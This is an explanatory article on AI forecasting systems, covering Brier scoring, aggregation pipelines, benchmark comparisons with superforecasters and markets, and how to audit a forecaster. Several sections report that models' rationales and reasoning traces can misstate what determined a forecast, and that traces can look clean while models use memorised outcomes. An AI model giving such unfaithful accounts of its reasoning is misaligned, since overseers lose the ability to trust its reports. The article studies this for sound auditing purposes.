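# How to trust, audit and correct an AI forecaster whose explanations may not show how it reached its forecasts

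## What an AI forecaster does and why its explanation can differ from its reasons

An AI forecaster is a computer system that estimates the probability of future events, such as a central bank cutting interest rates before July or a candidate winning an election. Most combine a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, with a search tool and a procedure for merging several attempts at a question into one probability. The user usually also gets a rationale, which is a written set of reasons, often with citations. The best systems have probably caught up with superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments), at least on the questions behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But a system's accuracy doesn't show whether its rationale gives the real basis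 for the probability, which is harder to establish.

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried two commercial AI forecasters and described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections, and Alexander asked how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to fall by half by 2040. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A competing system from Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how one reads an ambiguity in the question.

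FutureSearch's rationale treated success as a chain of requirements that all have to hold, and listed four obstacles:

- **Biology.** More than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine work have failed, and even the COVID lockdowns reduced rhinovirus infections only modestly.
- **Timeline.** The project's own roadmap puts commercial products at least five to seven years away, which leaves little time for late-stage trials, regulatory approval and mass deployment, all on a budget under $500 million.
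- **Adoption.** Few people will use a nasal spray regularly to avoid a mild illness. Cleaning the air in buildings is expensive, and a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant drop in infections.
- **Measurement.** The US does not routinely count colds, and the pandemic distorted the 2020–2026 baseline, so even a real halving might be hard to demonstrate.

The list is sensible, but it doesn't show why the forecast is 7%, because the rationale attaches no probability to any of the four items. If they were independent and equally likely to go well, each would need about a 51% chance to produce a forecast of 7%. At 38% each the forecast would be 2%, and at 62% it would be 15%, yet the same four paragraphs would fit all three forecasts. The agreement with Preseen and with the human is mildly reassuring, but forecasters who read the same web pages can make the same mistake.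 The outcome is the real test of the forecast, and nobody will know it before 2040.

### Scoring the number

The modern practice of scoring forecasts of world events owes a lot to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported the first large-scale geopolitical forecasting exercise, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university groups to compete on hundreds of questions like those its analysts face, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. Teams could use any method, and the most accurate group won, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, some of whose authors took part. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won the competition, and its best volunteers were the original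 superforecasters.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, reports that most of those questions were about events more than a month but less than a year away, and that the organisers picked ones where a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The cold question would have met neither condition. AI forecasters now compete in similar contests, the best known of which is ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, it includes only questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, and it compares the systems with superforecasters and the general public.

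The Brier score is the usual measure of forecast accuracy. For one question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower scores are better, with zero being perfect, and a forecaster who says 50% to every question gets 0.25.

If colds have not halved by 2040, FutureSearch's 7% forecast will score 0.07² = 0.0049 and Preseen's 8.8% will score 0.0077. If colds have halved, the scores will be 0.93² = 0.8649 and 0.8317. Even in 2040, we will learn almost nothing from this question about which system was better, because the likely outcome separates their scores by only about 0.003. It takes hundreds of questions to tell good forecasters apart.

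(Published scores come in variants. The IARPA tournament used Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no" and so comes out twice as large on a yes/no question. Epoch AI reports ForecastBench results on an adjusted scale from 0 to 100% where higher is better.)

The Brier score is popular because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster privately believes the probability is q but reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The score the forecaster should expect is therefore

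q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which multiplies out to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting the true belief gives the lowest expected score, and any other report raises that score by the square of the difference between p and q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 7% expects a score of 0.0651 for reporting 7%, 0.0700 for rounding down to zero, and 0.0820 for reporting 20% to look cautious. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

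"Honesty" here applies only to the number. A system that reached 7% by careful analysis gets the same score as one that copied 7% from a website or landed on it by luck, because the formula doesn't take reasons into account. A team that tunes its system to lower the Brier score is therefore selecting for good numbers, but does nothing to make the rationale show how the system reached them.

The Brier score also combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events it puts at 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose ten of a hundred events will happen. Ann gives every event a 10% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any event from another. Ben gives 30% to each of the ten that happen and 20% to each of the other ninety, so he separates them perfectly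 but his probabilities are badly off. Their scores are nearly equal, 0.090 for Ann and 0.085 for Ben. A statistician with past outcomes could correct Ben's forecasts by moving the higher ones towards 100% and the lower ones towards 0, but couldn't do this for Ann because her forecasts are all the same. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for a model's confidence in its own answers, which can also have either property without the other.

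Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 7% is neither well nor badly calibrated. Knowing that a system is well calibrated helps a reader judge the cold forecast only if that forecast is of the same kind as those on which the system was found to be well calibrated.

### How the system produces the number

Cassi's system, which led ForecastBench's main leaderboard in the Forecasting Research Institute's summer 2026 update, has a fairly typical design. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, gives the company's own account of it. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, retrieves current material from the web and filters out what is stale or irrelevant. Several models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, in the version described) then forecast from that material, and another language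 model analyses their reasoning and gives the final forecast. If the question also trades on a prediction market and the forecast differs a lot from the market price, a language model can review the forecast and change it. That step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, a large gain on this benchmark.

The AIA Forecaster, from the hedge fund Bridgewater, has been described publicly in more detail, and *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports how much the system's main steps contribute. Ten copies of a language model, called agents, work on the question independently. Each chooses what to search for, reads the results, uses them to search again, and then gives a probability and a written explanation. Single runs are erratic, since one may miss a key article and another may rely on the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind happen). On a set of 498 ForecastBench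 questions, one run chosen at random scored 0.1182 and the plain average of ten scored 0.1140.

When the team had a language model read all ten forecasts and settle on a number, the result was worse than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor with a narrower job worked better. It looks for points on which the ten runs disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and proposes a revised forecast along with its confidence in the revision. The system uses the revised forecast if that confidence is high and keeps the average if it is medium or low. This brought the score to 0.1125.

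The last step is a statistical adjustment. The team found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% where about 85% would be right. The system therefore applies a fixed formula that pushes every forecast away from 50% by raising the odds to the power √3 (about 1.73). Applying the formula to the plain average improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than either averaging ten runs or using the supervisor produced.

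Cassi says it makes no such correction because current models are already broadly well calibrated. A user can't tell from the number alone whether the system corrected it.

### Where the rationale and the number come apart

An explanation can differ from the forecaster's reasons when the system merges several forecasts into one. xAI's entry on ForecastBench, as Bastani and colleagues describe it, averages eight forecasts. Suppose six of the eight runs come out at 4% and two at 16%. The average is 7%, which no run produced or argued for, so any single rationale for it has to be written afterwards by a step outside the runs. FutureSearch's explanation of the cold forecast seems to have been written this way. It opens with the words "The agents' reasoning", in the third person, which suggests that a separate step wrote it once the research was over. Such a summary may be accurate, but in the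 example above it could also leave out that two runs gave success four times the probability the others did, which is probably what a careful reader would most want to know. In the AIA Forecaster, the supervisor can write a reasoned case for a revised number that the system then discards, so the best-argued text in the process may support a figure the user never sees.

The final adjustment is a clearer case, because the reason for it has nothing to do with the question being forecast. It is made because it improves language models' scores on average, which is a good reason. Alur and colleagues print part of one model's reasoning about whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the following month. The model starts from a base rate of roughly 61%, considers 62%, then settles on 60%, citing concerns about the Federal Reserve and thin summer trading. If the merged forecast were also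 60%, the formula would raise it to about 67%, even though the text argues for going slightly lower. In another example, a model lowers a forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns, and the formula would make that 99.8%. The same formula would turn the 7% cold forecast into about 1.1%, and the explanation could still list all four of FutureSearch's obstacles unchanged.

FutureSearch's current documentation describes two steps that follow the research. In the first, described in *World Modeling*, the system compares a new forecast with its answers to related questions and may change it to make them consistent. For example, a forecast of OpenAI's revenue should rest on the same assumptions as a forecast of when the company goes public. The user gets a short note on whether this step upheld or adjusted the raw number, which many systems don't offer. In the second, described in *Forecast*,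 the system keeps yes/no probabilities between 3% and 97%. These steps may not have affected the cold forecast, because the documentation describes the current product. The 3% minimum can't have applied to every forecast in July, when FutureSearch gave Alexander a 1% probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI.

All of this happens outside the model. Within a single run, the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before it answers) can also differ from the computation that produces the answer. Sarfati and colleagues found that the forecasting models they tested had largely arrived at a forecast before they wrote any reasoning, and that the traces were only partly accurate about which evidence mattered. So a rationale can accurately summarize ten traces and still leave out what determined the forecast, if the traces left it out.

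### Plausible, correct, faithful

An explanation can be good in at least three senses. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, correct if what it says about the world is true, and faithful if it reflects what actually determined the forecast. The contrast between plausible and faithful comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which criticizes researchers for repeatedly conflating the two. Correctness is separate from faithfulness because, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out, an explanation can be true and still describe different reasoning from what the model used.

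An explanation can be plausible, correct or faithful without being either of the others, as some invented examples from the cold forecast show. If the step that writes up the results added a neat paragraph about a vaccine trial that never took place, that paragraph would be only plausible. If it added that lockdowns barely reduced the spread of rhinovirus, that would be only correct, because readers would find the claim absurd and none of the runs used it. Suppose instead that the rationale is "The forecast is low because the model misread 2040 as 2030." This would persuade nobody that colds won't be cured, and the deadline it relies on is wrong. But if the model did misread the date, this is the only faithful explanation of the three, and by far the most useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the number.

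Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't have needed the explanation. People judge how plausible it is instead. Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the system when it highlighted meaningful words, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how it reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and recommend asking how faithful a method is and on which kinds of input.

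*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is about language models that account for human choices, but its argument also applies to models that account for their own forecasts. Accurate predictions and convincing reasons show that a system can predict well and write persuasively, but not that the reasons led to the predictions. The system may produce a forecast first and then write a justification for it. One test is to give a language model the 7% forecast and the 212 sources and ask it to write a rationale. If that rationale is as persuasive as the original, then the original's persuasiveness is not evidence of how the system arrived at 7%.

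People also give explanations that differ from their actual reasons. Wang cites experiments in which participants gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. A superforecaster's write-up might be no more faithful than a machine's. But a client can question a superforecaster and has usually seen a record of their scored forecasts, which earned the client's trust more than the write-up did.

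The same goes for machines with a track record. A trader who asks an AI forecaster about hundreds of short-term questions can judge it by its Brier score without reading its rationales. This doesn't work for questions like the one about colds, where the score arrives too late and the user has no better judgement to check the forecast against. The general problem is how people can supervise systems that are better than they are at a task, which AI safety researchers call scalable oversight. The obvious method is to read the system's stated reasons, but this depends heavily on those being its real reasons. For example, a funder who knows of a nasal spray that people enjoy using might ask how far that should move the 7% forecast. It should move a good deal if doubts about adoption were holding the number down, but it might hardly move if the number came from a base rate for ambitious health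 campaigns and the AI added the paragraph about adoption afterwards.

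## Checking that the system is really more accurate than your experts

Suppose an organisation already pays a panel of experts for forecasts, and a company offers to sell it an AI forecaster that is supposedly more accurate. The organisation can check this without reading a single rationale. A fair test works like this:

1. Ask about events that haven't happened yet, and record every forecast before anyone knows the outcome.
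2. Put the same questions to the system and the experts at the same time.
3. Take the difference between the two scores on each question, and look at both the average difference and how much the differences vary.
4. Score a forecast that costs nothing as well, such as the current price on a prediction market.
5. Decide beforehand how small a difference would matter, and ask enough questions to detect it.

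The public contests between people and machines all fall short of this standard in some way. But in the two best live ones, the top AI systems and the top human forecasters now have scores too close to show which group is more accurate.

### Testing on events that haven't happened yet

Live tests are slow, so developers often try their systems on events that are already over. The danger is leakage, which means that information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. The model may have read about the event in training, or its search tool may return an article from after the event. Even a small leak matters in a close contest. On past ForecastBench questions the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. A leak on only 2% of the questions, if it cut the score on those from 0.15 to zero, would improve the average by 0.003, which is the whole of that lead. (Alur and colleagues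 did look for leaks, and found them in 1.65% of search results.)

Claims of accuracy based on past events have a poor track record. The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* introduced a bot in 2024, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that supposedly beat experienced human forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them. It was tested on 177 questions that had already resolved. The researcher Danny Halawi tried a different set of questions and didn't get the same result. In the quarter when the bot was introduced, a team of the best bots lost clearly to a team of professional forecasters in a live contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

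*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore what they know when told to, using nine models and 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the nine training cutoffs (the date at which a model's training data ends), so every model had probably seen the answers. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model had. The researchers told the models to use only information from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both groups.

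They did much better on the old questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models memorise elections and wars more deeply because the press covers them more. If so, leakage is worst on the questions that governments and foundations care about most.

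The old questions do not seem to have been much easier, since human forecasters on Metaculus found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ran to about the end of the year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have known about. A buyer can run a similar check on a vendor's record by plotting accuracy against the date of the questions and looking for a sudden drop at the model's training cutoff. GPT-5.1's Brier score got worse by about 0.13 right at its cutoff, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at its later one.

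Reading the reasoning traces doesn't catch the problem. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the traces for references to anything after the cutoff, and human checkers agreed with it 94% of the time on a small sample. A few leaks were obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. But with the instruction in place, 98.8% of traces from the three reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) were clean, compared with 98.2% for the other six models. The reasoning models still had the larger gap between old and new questions, 0.097 compared with 0.067.

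The models with the cleanest traces leaked the most, but the difference was only 0.6 percentage points between two small groups of models, which is weak evidence for a general rule. There is stronger evidence that clean traces can be misleading, because nearly all the traces looked clean while the scores showed that the models were still using what they remembered. In one clean trace, about whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, Gemini reasoned that wars seldom end within a year, suggested a starting point of 10 to 20%, and forecast 4%. The trace doesn't show whether that forecast came from good judgement or memory.

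### Asking both sides the same questions

ForecastBench uses only questions about future events, which removes the problem of leakage. Its weakness is that the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. The 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering new questions ever since.

The Forecasting Research Institute based its announcement of likely parity in July 2026 on this comparison. It tested each leading system against the assumption that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the one-sided p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. The values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these is good evidence of a difference in accuracy. They aren't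 evidence of equality either, because a test with too few questions usually gives a high p-value even when one side is better.

By October the superforecasters and the best AI systems had almost identical scores. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special preparation. The scale is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score adjusted for difficulty, so a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The 0.1-point gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems is a difference of about 0.0006 in B.

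Superforecasters are also a stricter standard than most organisations need. Harford recalls that Tetlock, in his 2005 book, found that subject specialists barely did better than dart-throwing chimps. If nobody has scored an organisation's experts, a system as accurate as superforecasters is probably more accurate than they are, at least on the kinds of question in ForecastBench. But the organisation would be relying on the adjustment for difficulty, the only link between the human forecasts of 2024 and the machine forecasts of 2026.

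On the half of the benchmark that comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, ForecastBench adjusts a forecaster's squared error by subtracting the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, and a negative score means they were more accurate than the market. An AI system that beats the market by the same amount on different questions gets the same adjusted score. This could be unfair, because *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that forecasters' lead over the market depends on the mix of questions and is largest, on average, when the price is near 50%. But giving the superforecasters the same mix as the AI systems changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

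The published index is less stable than the adjusted score behind it. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though their two-year-old forecasts hadn't changed, because newer questions had made the whole pool harder. Cassi passed the superforecasters on this half of the benchmark at the end of June. Anyone following the contest should compare different forecasters' indexes on the same date, and never one forecaster's index across dates.

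Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the sharpest criticism of the parity claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has money at stake, but its objections are specific and several are right. The human forecasts date from 2024, while the machines keep improving. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although Good Judgment Project research found that teams consistently beat individuals. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, seem to need a sports database more than judgement about an unprecedented event.

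Metaculus's contests address much of this. Each season, Metaculus picks a team of ten professional forecasters for their records on the site, and the team answers the same live questions as the bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The questions ranged from how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter to whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the bot team by their results on other questions, which the professionals didn't answer. Choosing and scoring the bots on the same questions would have counted their luck as skill.

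The measure here is a logarithmic score. On a question that resolves "yes", the bot team gets 100 times the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the professionals' probability, so zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season in which the two teams have met:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
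|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20.03 if they gave 50% to the things that happened and the professionals gave them 61%. They would score −0.26 if the professionals gave 50.1%. The summer p-value was 0.935, so the data show no sign of a real gap, but they don't rule one out. The margin of error, worked out from the p-value, is roughly six points in either direction, compared with under four in the spring.

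Good Judgment's July statement that Metaculus's professionals had led every contest "by a large margin" was true of most earlier seasons, but the spring and summer results have made it out of date. Its objections to old human baselines and to people working alone don't apply to Metaculus. Two of its other objections still hold. Metaculus scores only one forecast per question, so it doesn't test how well people and machines update as news comes in. And nobody has published a contest against superforecasters working in teams the way Good Judgment runs them, on questions from real clients. Good Judgment reports that language models haven't equalled its superforecasters in its client work, but says the sample is small and gives no figures. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would update the human baseline but may not have the superforecasters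 work in teams.

The bot team combined the ten best bots, and no vendor sells that combination. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while the team scored −1.25. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the average bot does not match the professionals. Metaculus also ranked people and bots individually. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four.

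The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, provides weaker evidence because it has only about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten reports that in spring 2026 people came first and second and Preseen's AI came third. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on 20 August, with the summer cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, but compares these results to exhibition matches. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans, citing ForecastBench and The Economist's report of 16 September on the Metaculus Cup. "Equal" fits the evidence, but showing that AI forecasters "beat" top humans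 would take more than the cup's few dozen questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself described its results as more consistent with parity than with an AI win.

### Beating the market price

Many of the events in these contests also trade on prediction markets, where the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens serves as a public probability. Market prices are hard to beat, and ForecastBench includes them in the question, so a system can get an excellent score by repeating the price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

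Some algebra shows what a system has to do to add anything. If the market price is m, the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected difference between their Brier scores is

(p − q)² − (m − q)² = (p − m)(p + m − 2q).

This is zero when p = m, so a system that copies the market price ties with the market. Moving away from the price helps only if the true probability is closer to the system's forecast than to the price. If the market is at 36% and the system forecasts 46%, the system improves on the market only if the true probability is above 41%, the midpoint. A system that departs from the price for bad reasons will do worse than one that copies it.

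Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with market prices, using data as of 11 August 2026. These entries had at least 50 resolved market questions each and came from a pool of 572 entries and 423,396 resolved forecasts, with reference and dummy models excluded. Dominus reports that 442 of the 527 scored significantly worse than the market price "they were handed", and that none demonstrably beat it. The second finding holds up, but the first needs a correction because the entries were compared with a later price than the one they were shown. The price in the question dates from ten days before the forecasts were due, while the scoring rule and Dominus's count of 442 use the price on the due date. The later price is more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. An entry that copied the price it was shown would therefore trail the later price by about 0.0076, which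 over thousands of questions could be enough to place it among the 442.

Dominus also calculates that a forecaster that copied the older price would score 70.93 on the public index. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that. This is the fairer count of entries that added nothing to the information they were given, although it doesn't account for luck. The newer price is still a reasonable target for a system with web access, which could have looked it up.

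Only two forecasters came close to showing a real lead over the due-date price. Cassi's system was ahead by 0.0220 and the superforecasters by 0.0173, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. These results would be convincing if they were the only two tests, but Dominus ran 527 and estimates that luck alone would put about two entries ahead at the usual threshold. The article still defends reading the two results without correcting for the number of tests, because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks earlier. That reason holds for the superforecasters but not really for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it was at the top of this same leaderboard, on mostly the same questions.

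The superforecasters could see the market price too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So the comparison with machines is fair in this respect, but when both sides start from a good answer, it doesn't show much about how either would do without one. ForecastBench withheld the price from its own baseline models, which have no access to news. They scored 68.1 with the price, which is worse than if they had copied it, and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time.

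Those baseline models are much weaker than a commercial system that searches the web, so 51.5 is not an estimate of what Cassi or FutureSearch would score, but it shows how much of a respectable score can come from the market price. The other half of ForecastBench has questions generated from data series such as conflict counts and economic statistics. Most of these have no market price to copy, and AI systems do well on them. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only that half. This suggests that copying prices doesn't fully explain how well AI systems score, though machines have their clearest advantage in looking up data and working out base rates.

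The Financial Times compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the test went back to November 2024 and controlled for the model's training cutoff, and the AI did as well as the market but no better. The AI's rationales suggest this was because it based its forecasts on the market's. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and a week before the September 2025 meeting it named the CME FedWatch Tool and Polymarket as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

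That conclusion is plausible, but the test is small. The Fed normally sets rates eight times a year, so it made about fourteen decisions between November 2024 and July 2026. Good Judgment's best example of humans doing better is the September 2025 meeting, when the Fed cut rates. Its superforecasters had stayed at 100% for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters beat it by 0.0064 on that question, and they would have received the worst possible score if the Fed had not cut. The tie with the market is more informative, since any leakage in a test on past decisions would have helped the AI.

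The rationales were useful here because they mentioned the system's reliance on the market. If they hadn't, the system could still have relied on it. A buyer who wants to know what a system contributes can compare its accuracy with that of the market price on questions that have one, and run it again on the same questions with the market websites blocked. The comparison with the market price matters if the organisation can look up a price anyway. The run with the websites blocked is a better guide to questions like the one about colds, which may have no market worth copying.

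A system can be useful even if it doesn't beat the market. The AIA Forecaster is less accurate than the consensus on heavily traded markets, but Flahavan notes in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that combining its forecast with the price gives better accuracy than the price alone. This can happen only if some of its departures from the market contain information that the price lacks.

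### How many questions it takes

For a paired comparison the number of questions is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

where d is the true average difference in Brier score and s is the standard deviation of the differences across questions. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is there.

If s is 0.15, detecting a true difference of 0.01 takes about 1,760 questions, and detecting 0.02 takes about 440. Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed. A difference of 0.01 matters, since a forecaster would lose that much by being ten percentage points away from the true probability on every question. Detecting the gap of 0.0006 between superforecasters and the best AI in October would take over 400,000 questions, so nobody will ever find out which of them is really ahead by that much, and nobody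 needs to know.

Pairing keeps the required number of questions manageable. Some questions are hard for everyone, and when both sides answer the same ones, that shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose instead that the two sides answered separate sets of questions, as on ForecastBench, and nobody adjusted for difficulty. If each side's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 6,270 questions per side.

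The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption, and a pilot should replace it with a measured value. When two forecasters usually give similar forecasts, the differences between their scores vary less, so the test needs fewer questions. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters against the market implies a standard deviation of only about 0.065, in which case about 330 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01.

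Correlation between questions, by contrast, raises the number required. Ten questions about whether ten stock indexes will rise this month are closer to one question than to ten, because a single shock can settle them all. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, from 1,760 to about 6,500. An organisation can avoid much of this increase by spreading its questions over unrelated subjects and months.

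Real contests, including those described with phrases like "statistically indistinguishable", use far fewer questions. Metaculus's professionals and bots answered 99 of the same questions in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' record on ForecastBench's market questions is based on 57. Alur and colleagues compared the AIA Forecaster with live markets on 64 questions, and said this was too few to tell the two apart.

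A buyer who only needs the system to be about as good as the experts should choose the largest shortfall it could tolerate, say 0.01, and accept the system only if the 95% confidence interval rules out anything worse. Unlike a test for a difference, this test is harder for the system to pass when the sample is small, as it should be. If the system and the experts are equally accurate, the system needs the same 1,760 questions to have an 80% chance of passing.

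If an organisation compares 20 equally good systems from different vendors, and luck moves each one's average score by about 0.01, the best of the 20 will look almost 0.02 better than it is. To avoid this error, the organisation can pick the winner on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another, as Metaculus does for its bot team.

Few organisations will ever put 1,760 questions to their experts. With 100 questions and the same assumptions, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is about 0.042, which is the penalty for being 20 percentage points off on every question. That is enough to identify a very inaccurate system or very inaccurate experts. To detect smaller differences, they will have to rely on the public contests, where somebody else chose the questions.

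## Finding which questions the track record covers

The questions behind the public results mostly resolve within months, have a yes or no answer, and don't depend on a policy that may never happen. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, ForecastBench's resolved questions tend to cover short-range topics with plenty of data, while the longer-range ones that need more judgement have not yet resolved. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested several families of language models on events after their training cutoffs and found that accuracy depended heavily on what they asked and how they asked it. Giving the models recent news improved their forecasts in some fields and made them worse in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours.

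Real events are a poor way to measure some of these differences because each happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore built a test from simulated worlds, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers run a game or a disease model up to some point, save it, and give language models a written report on that world's state and questions about its future. Then they replay the world 1,000 times from the saved point. If a disaster happens in 30 of the replays, its probability was about 3%, and they can score a forecast against that figure instead of a single outcome.

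The 24 models in the November 2026 version had no search tools, saw only part of the saved state, and ran at their lowest reasoning settings where the researchers could choose. A commercial system would probably make smaller errors, so the results are more useful for identifying which kinds of question models forecast badly than for estimating how large such a system's errors would be.

### Longer horizons

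An earlier version of the test, by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), used only Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. On yes/no questions about events 30 turns ahead, nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205. At 210 turns the average was 0.264, which is worse than answering 50% every time. On numerical questions, such as how much gold a civilisation would have, the average error grew almost fivefold. Nobody knows how many real years a turn corresponds to, so we can't tell from these figures when a real forecast stops being useful.

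The evidence on human forecasters is better. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose things that rarely change, such as national borders and the list of countries with nuclear weapons, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on the topics where expertise hadn't helped at shorter range. If the same is true of machines, a system with no advantage on a subject over six months is unlikely to have one over ten years.

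According to Longterm Wiki, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute reported on their accuracy in September 2025, but it could score only the short-term forecasts, so the report covers about three years. No AI forecaster has a track record nearly as long as the fourteen years left on the cold forecast.

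### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question is about how likely one event is if another happens, for example how likely the stock market is to crash if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, seemingly because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts he talked to expect the systems to improve gradually but think they are still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new measurement.

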